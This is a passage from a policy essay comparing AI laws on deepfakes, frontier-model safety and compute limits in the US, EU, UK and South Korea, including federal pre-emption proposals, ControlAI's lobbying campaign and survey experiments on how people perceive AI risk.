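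The table shows what would happen to each law under the successive federal proposals, as far as their wording allows an answer.

| Federal measure | SB 53: frontier safety | AB 2013: training data | SB 942: watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, rejected July 2025 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Survives unless a court strikes it down | Survives unless a court strikes it down | Survives unless a court strikes it down |
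| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Mostly displaced | Probably displaced | Watermark duty probably displaced, the rest survives |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Mostly displaced | Survives | Survives |
| Revised FRONTIER Act summary, November 2026 | Survives where stronger | Should survive | Should survive |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Survives where stronger | Should survive | Should survive |

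Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard should provide at least as much protection as the laws it pre-empts. The June draft fails that test for two of the three laws. It would have removed California's binding rule on disclosing training data without replacing it, and replaced the state's binding rule on watermarks with voluntary guidelines to be developed by a federal centre.

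### A ceiling or a floor?

The FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks later, dropped the distinction between development and use. It instead listed subjects on which states could not impose new duties on developers: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. AB 2013 and SB 942 would survive because they deal with other subjects. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive too, which matters because the federal bill has none.

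The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan says the pre-emption clause matches what the Act itself regulates and preserves state laws that protect children. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not appear to spare laws already in force. Courts would find a list of subjects easier to apply than the June draft, because they would not have to decide when a model's development had ended.

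The July bill could still leave a gap between state and federal rules, because developers would have up to a year after enactment to begin following a federal framework. If the state laws lapsed at once, companies could go for months without any enforceable safety plan. AVERI, the auditing group, wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Congress could prevent the gap by ending each state duty on the day its federal equivalent begins.

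Other critics objected to any federal ceiling. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption in the June draft a "generational mistake" that would stop states from responding to new harms. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed the draft as a whole, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

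On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep stronger state laws. Targeted News Service reported that the full text was still to come, and it will need to define "stronger". For a company's second violation of a reporting rule, New York can impose a fine of up to $3 million, while the July bill would allow $1 million a day. If New York treats the lapse as a single violation, its law is stronger for a report one day late but weaker for one a week late.

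AI regulation could follow American health privacy law, which compares state and federal rules provision by provision and keeps the state rules that protect patients better. Developers could then meet the shortest deadline and the broadest reporting duty without breaking any other rule.

The SAFE AI Act would take a similar approach. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published its outline on the same day as Trahan's summary. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would give the government emergency powers over dangerous models. Jacobs called the act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would leave room for her state's own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

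The best objection to a federal floor is that fifty states could each add different requirements to it. If ten states required separate audits at $1 million each, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on largely duplicate audits. But states can prevent much of this by accepting each other's paperwork. SB 53 already allows California to accept reports made under a suitable federal law. I think a federal floor is the better choice for safety duties while nobody knows which rules work, provided one audit can satisfy every state.

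Shared enforcement is another way to keep states involved, but it needs careful drafting. The June draft let state attorneys general sue developers that broke the federal audit rules, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would have blocked or paused the state's case. An administration that wanted to protect a company could have filed a weak case and let it drag on.

Congress has little time left to settle any of this. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July and has not voted on it, the June draft was never a formal bill, and the SAFE AI Act exists only in outline. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect on 1 January. Unless Congress acts in December, the next Congress will begin with three states regulating frontier developers and no federal statute displacing their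 laws. Delay also weakens the case for a federal ceiling, since developers will already have paid to comply with the state rules.

### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act sets common rules for all member states but divides enforcement. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has sole power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the duties on AI systems, including the requirements to mark and label synthetic media.

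Suppose a German company builds a video app on an American model, and a user makes a sexual deepfake with the app and posts it on X. The AI Office supervises the model's developer, and a German authority checks whether the app marks its videos as AI-generated. The Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, examines how X manages the risk. German police and prosecutors deal with the user. An EU directive gives every member country until June 2027 to criminalise sharing such deepfakes, but each country writes and enforces its own law.

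This division matches each body's expertise fairly well. One office can build a team that understands frontier models, while police and courts work in the victim's language. When one company provides both the model and the system built on it, as with Grok, the AI Office can supervise both, which avoids some disputes about where the model ends and the system begins.

Differences between national authorities weaken enforcement of the EU's AI Act. Several governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and an app maker may prefer to be based in a country whose regulator has few staff. EU countries also have less room to experiment than American states, because they generally can't add their own requirements for AI systems that the Act covers. Denmark has more freedom with its deepfake proposal because the proposal uses copyright law.

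The AI Act is therefore the kind of ceiling that many American groups oppose. But EU countries gave up their own powers in exchange for a full set of common rules, including binding ones on training data, watermarks and frontier safety. The June draft in Washington offered the states much less in return.

### One statute in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers both synthetic media and large models, and the Ministry of Science and ICT oversees both. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI and must clearly label realistic fake images, sound and video, though artistic works may carry a less intrusive label. If a system was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets the ministry's other conditions, its developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry.

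South Korea has no states with their own AI laws, so its parliament did not have to decide where development ends and use begins to divide power between governments. A company that trains a large model and sells a video generator deals with one ministry. The Act still sets separate duties for the two activities, which suggests that distinguishing between levels is useful even when one authority regulates all of them.

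A single statute covers everything, but its penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry also has to promote the AI industry, so it may hesitate to punish the companies it is trying to help.

The Act's duties apply to businesses, so a teenager who makes a deepfake of a classmate falls outside it. Since 2024, knowingly possessing or watching sexual deepfakes has been a crime in Korea, punishable by up to three years in prison. Local police investigate those cases, and the science ministry is not involved.

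## If only a few rules can pass, which should come first?

Most legislatures pass AI law a piece at a time, though South Korea put rules for synthetic media and large models into one statute. American states enacted only about one in eight of the AI bills introduced in 2025, and Congress has passed very little. Anyone who wants AI regulated therefore has to decide what to ask for first, and four agendas have serious support.

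### Four agendas

ITIF would begin with what people do with AI. In 2024 it wrote that "Congress should outlaw the nonconsensual distribution of all sexually explicit images", real or fake, and Congress did so a year later with the TAKE IT DOWN Act. ITIF's best argument is that many harms blamed on AI are older than AI, so a general law covers more of them. A chatbot can leak customers' details, but the United States had nearly 1,800 data breaches in 2022, and a breach law written only for AI would have missed most of them. ITIF's agenda would do much less about a model that causes harm before anyone uses it.

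*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes the fullest case for starting with transparency from developers, although it endorses no particular bill. Bommasani and colleagues find "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. They want companies to publish more, outsiders to evaluate models, whistleblowers to be protected and somebody to collect reports of harm. Governments would then have the facts they need to write stricter rules well, which matters because early choices are hard to undo and a badly designed licence could last for decades. However, transparency rules can't prevent a disaster unless somebody also has the power to act on the information.

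Supporters of limits on compute think there may be no time to learn from experience. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argues for a treaty to postpone superintelligence. Since no later law could reverse extinction, other rules can wait if the risk is anywhere near that high.

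Senator Bernie Sanders has come closest to this agenda in Congress. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Developers could still train models in existing data centres, so the bill would slow the growth of compute without capping any training run. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

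The ban in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* depends on its definition of superintelligence, which includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection is fair, since "match" and "broad range" plausibly describe models that companies sell today. A compute cap avoids this problem because an inspector can count operations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also reports that the bill has little chance in the current Congress.

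Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants a modest rule at every level. In *Our Priorities*, ARI asks Congress to prevent non-consensual deepfakes, require reports and dangerous-capability tests for the most advanced models, and make cloud companies check their customers. Nobody knows which danger will arrive first, so a modest rule against each gives some protection whichever it is. The rules also support each other, because regulators can use a register of large clusters to see who could be training a frontier model, then use test results to learn what those developers have made.

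The weakness of ARI's agenda is that it doesn't rank its 26 recommendations. Suppose three of them became separate bills, each with an independent 40% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passed would be 78% (1 − 0.6^3), but the chance that all three passed would be only 6% (0.4^3). Supporters of a balanced package would probably end up with one piece of it, whichever was easiest to pass.

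### Why ControlAI changed its agenda

After campaigning on scaling, the EU AI Act and deepfakes, ControlAI put its effort into a single campaign against superintelligence, which it says began in March 2025. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* asks governments to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and to prohibit dangerous abilities that might lead to it, such as automated AI research. Companies would need a licence for advanced development and, before running a model, would have to show that it would not use forbidden abilities. The plan calls for briefing legislators, officials and journalists one by one and asking each to take a public position.

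ControlAI gave its reasons in *Designing the DIP*, arguing that existing plans "address only parts of the problem" and do so slowly and in secret. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, later gave a more practical explanation in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026). He wrote that ControlAI began with short campaigns to get its funding going, then raised money for a long-term campaign on superintelligence. It started that campaign with traditional methods, but found their effects hard to measure and turned to direct briefings. The effects of the early campaigns are no easier to measure, although ControlAI claims to have "ensured" that the communiqué of the 2023 Bletchley summit did not endorse scaling.

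By 5 May 2026, ControlAI's new campaign had persuaded 125 British legislators to sign a statement that superintelligent systems would compromise national security and that Britain should regulate the most powerful AI. Ninety-three sat at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff members briefed the politicians, and nearly half of those they met who had not already given their support then signed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, posted by lgonza, is the source of these figures. Its two authors disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

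They compare the campaign with eight others and rank it at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. A comparison they leave out is with ControlAI's own deepfake campaign, for which ControlAI reports 64 British legislators in about seven months:

- Deepfakes: 64 ÷ 7 ≈ 9 legislators a month
- Superintelligence: 125 ÷ 16 ≈ 8 legislators a month

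On this measure, the change of subject made almost no difference. That still counts in Alfour's favour, because people had warned him that politicians would not discuss extinction at all, but it does not show that the new campaign is better at changing the law.

So far it has not changed any. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by early May. ControlAI had meanwhile raised its demands. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the group moved from raising awareness to arguing for a prohibition once legislators understood the issue better.

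On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Ministers matter more than backbenchers in Britain because the government controls most of Parliament's time. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Some of those meetings were surely routine, but a campaign that mainly briefs backbenchers will struggle to overcome that difference.

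ControlAI is also working abroad. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, reported that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 American congressional offices (Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*). He also says its work led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian parliament.

### The dispute over "The Spectre"

Alfour published his essay on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He argued that the AI safety community keeps finding respectable alternatives to telling politicians plainly about extinction. He counted technical research, model testing and cautious policy work among these alternatives, and called the pattern "the Spectre". As evidence that plain speaking works, he cited the 112 legislators who had signed by then.

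The replies to *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* were divided. One critic counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the signatories, about 5% of its 650 seats. The critic looked up five of the 35 at random and found that one had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing on AI or comments about deepfakes, Grok and the climate effects of data centres. Alfour answered that he was showing that experts had been wrong to call the subject politically impossible, not writing an impact report.

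Both have a case. The signatures refute the claim that politicians won't sign a warning about extinction, but they don't show that a researcher who tests models would do more good by briefing MPs. The briefings may also depend on such research. The critic noticed that the MP who spoke about superintelligence had relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests models.

A second argument was about the old deepfake campaign. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called it misleading. He thought it used carefully selected statistics to exaggerate the problem, and he guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. He added that if AI posed no risk of extinction, deepfakes would not justify substantial regulation on cost-benefit grounds. Alfour replied that the campaign page was written for the general public, that the full arguments were in the policy report, and that most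 people find sexual deepfakes abhorrent whatever they think about extinction. He also pointed out that Habryka had never set out his cost-benefit case.

ControlAI did overstate one point when it wrote on its campaign page that no laws effectively targeted the creation and circulation of deepfakes. Sharing a sexual deepfake became a crime in England and Wales in January 2024, the campaign's second month. The Grok scandal has since supported ControlAI's view of the size of the problem.

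Habryka's cost-benefit objection is too broad because ControlAI's proposals included duties with very different costs. Removing an image within 48 hours costs platforms little, while requiring cloud companies to search their customers' files would cost far more. Nobody in the thread could prove ControlAI's motives, but the suspicion alone is a practical reason not to treat deepfake laws as a stepping stone to something else. Victims' groups and civil libertarians may stop cooperating if they think they are being used.

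### Does attention to one danger reduce concern about another?

Critics of the extinction debate often say that it distracts people from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Each participant read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content differed. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

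| Experiment | Participants | Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause them: up 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Their impact: down 0.42 on a 10-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No significant change in capability, likelihood or impact after correction |

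The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the 5-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about anything else. The fall in May is the only result that supports the distraction theory, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. But the June participants were all American, so that experiment could not show whether British readers had reacted differently.

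*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the finding as an example of a broader rule that claims of one concern distracting from another are usually false. That may be true of worry, but Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions to a few minutes of reading. Their experiments don't show what happens in a legislature, where a committee with time for one AI bill has to choose even if its members care about every risk equally.

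People also differ in what moves them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction came last overall. Deepfakes were not one of the six themes, but the strong results for children suggest a campaign about pupils and nudification apps would do well.

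This seems to contradict Alfour, who considers persuasion the easiest step, but he was describing politicians who had agreed to a meeting. Someone with half an hour to ask questions may react differently from someone reading one sentence on a screen. A movement could reasonably brief legislators about extinction and talk to voters about their children, as long as it did not hide either aim.

Polls offer less guidance than campaigners suggest. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk and employs two of the four researchers behind the message test, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. In that survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, but people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. A Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Trippenbach and colleagues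 found 77% of Americans worried that AI could stir up political chaos. These questions measure worry, so they don't show whether voters would rather have a ban on deepfakes or an audit of frontier developers.

Trippenbach and his co-authors add that when the public ranks an issue low, officials and lobbyists mostly decide the outcome. That explains better than public opinion does why so many frontier bills have ended up as disclosure rules, which developers find easiest to accept.

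### What has become law since 2023

| Level | In force, or in force by January 2027 | Failed, revoked or pending |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | British offences of sharing and creating sexual deepfakes; TAKE IT DOWN Act; marking rules in China, California and the EU; EU ban on nudification systems | California's and Hawaii's election deepfake laws struck down; DEFIANCE Act and NO FAKES Act pending |
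| Model development | EU duties on general-purpose models; frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois; South Korea's AI Basic Act | SB 1047 vetoed; FRONTIER Act pending |
| Training compute | US export controls on chips | 2023 reporting order revoked; Romney's bill lapsed; chip bills pending; no cap anywhere |

Rules on content and on developers have both advanced, while governments have mostly used compute to decide which developers to regulate. Deepfake laws have not stopped American states from passing frontier laws. California, New York and Illinois all enacted theirs after Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

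Britain is the best example for people who suspect that deepfake laws delay regulation of powerful models. It has created two deepfake offences and is legislating against nudification tools, but the government has not delivered the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful models. The deepfake laws may have let ministers look active while they put off the harder task. But ministers also met with the industry hundreds of times, and those meetings alone could explain the delay.

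Deepfake laws may have helped frontier laws indirectly. The moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 threatened both, so their supporters had a common reason to oppose it. An exception for child safety, like the one December's executive order called for, could divide them, because people who care mainly about children could accept pre-emption once their own laws were safe. Supporters of frontier rules therefore have a selfish reason to defend state deepfake laws, even if they consider deepfakes a minor problem.

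None of this proves that one kind of law caused or prevented another. Too few governments have legislated, and a scandal such as Grok's can influence which laws pass more than any strategy does.

### Testing the agendas in three possible worlds

The right order depends on facts that nobody knows yet. It may be that only the largest training runs produce dangerous models. Alternatively, a dangerous ability could spread to cheap models soon after it first appears. Or models may never develop significant catastrophic abilities, and most serious harm could come from people using ordinary models for fraud, abuse or careless decisions.

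| Agenda | Danger needs the largest runs | Danger spreads quickly to cheap models | Harm comes from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses and content first | **Fails worst:** acts too late | Useful where banks, hosts or DNA suppliers can block an attack | Works best |
| Developer transparency first | Gives warning but cannot stop a run | Gives defenders some notice | Helps little, since many of the companies are too small to be covered |
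| Limits on compute first | Works best, if rivals accept the same limit | **Fails worst:** misses the cheap copies | **Fails worst:** leaves existing models in use |
| A modest rule at each level | Gives warning and shows where large runs happen | Gives notice and some defences | Helps, but less than a full set of rules on use |

If only the largest training runs can produce dangerous models, regulating uses and content first is the worst choice. Governments could enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act perfectly and still be unable to stop a model that escaped during testing, because there would be no user to prosecute and no post to remove.

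Limits on compute work worst if dangerous abilities spread to models that need little compute to train. Society would give up the benefits of the largest models, and people would soon find the same abilities in models below the limit. A cap could avoid this only if it were so low, and adopted so early, that nobody ever trained the first dangerous model. MIRI proposes very strict limits for this reason, and their strictness makes them very hard to enforce.

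Compute limits are again the least effective option if most harm comes from ordinary use. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 1/2,000 of the compute set as the American threshold, and a cap on new training would not stop people from using existing copies.

Limits on compute therefore come last in two of the three worlds, but the choice should also account for how much more is at stake in some worlds than in others. Suppose a cap costs $200 billion in every world, lowers expected losses by $500 billion in the world where only the largest training runs are dangerous, and achieves nothing elsewhere. The cap is then worth having only if the probability of that world is above 40% (200 ÷ 500). A reporting law that costs $1 billion and lowers expected losses in that world by $20 billion is worth having if the probability is above 5%.

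These figures are only illustrations, but rules that impose little burden generally need less certainty to justify them. Someone who counts extinction as an almost unlimited loss would favour a cap even if extinction were unlikely without one. Much of the argument between MIRI and its critics is about how likely extinction is without a cap and whether a cap would work at all.

The second world may also follow the first. A dangerous ability could appear first in one of the largest models and reach much cheaper ones about a year later. Legislators would then need developers to be reporting and testing before the ability appeared, and defences such as DNA screening to be in place before it reached the cheaper models. Screening has to be ready by the time the ability is first detected, so it would be too late to pass the law on defences after that warning.

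The order also depends on which laws a country already has. The United States has a federal law against sexual deepfakes but no federal statute on frontier safety, so the next federal rule would probably do more good if it covered developers. British legislators face a similar choice. In a country with neither kind of law, a criminal ban on sharing sexual deepfakes is quick to write and helps people being harmed now.

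Transparency rules for developers are never the best or worst agenda in the table, but they are useful as an early step because they help show which world we are in. If test results and incident reports show dangerous abilities only in the largest models, and those abilities take years to spread, the case for limiting compute becomes much stronger. If small models gain them within months, governments should focus on protecting the likely targets.
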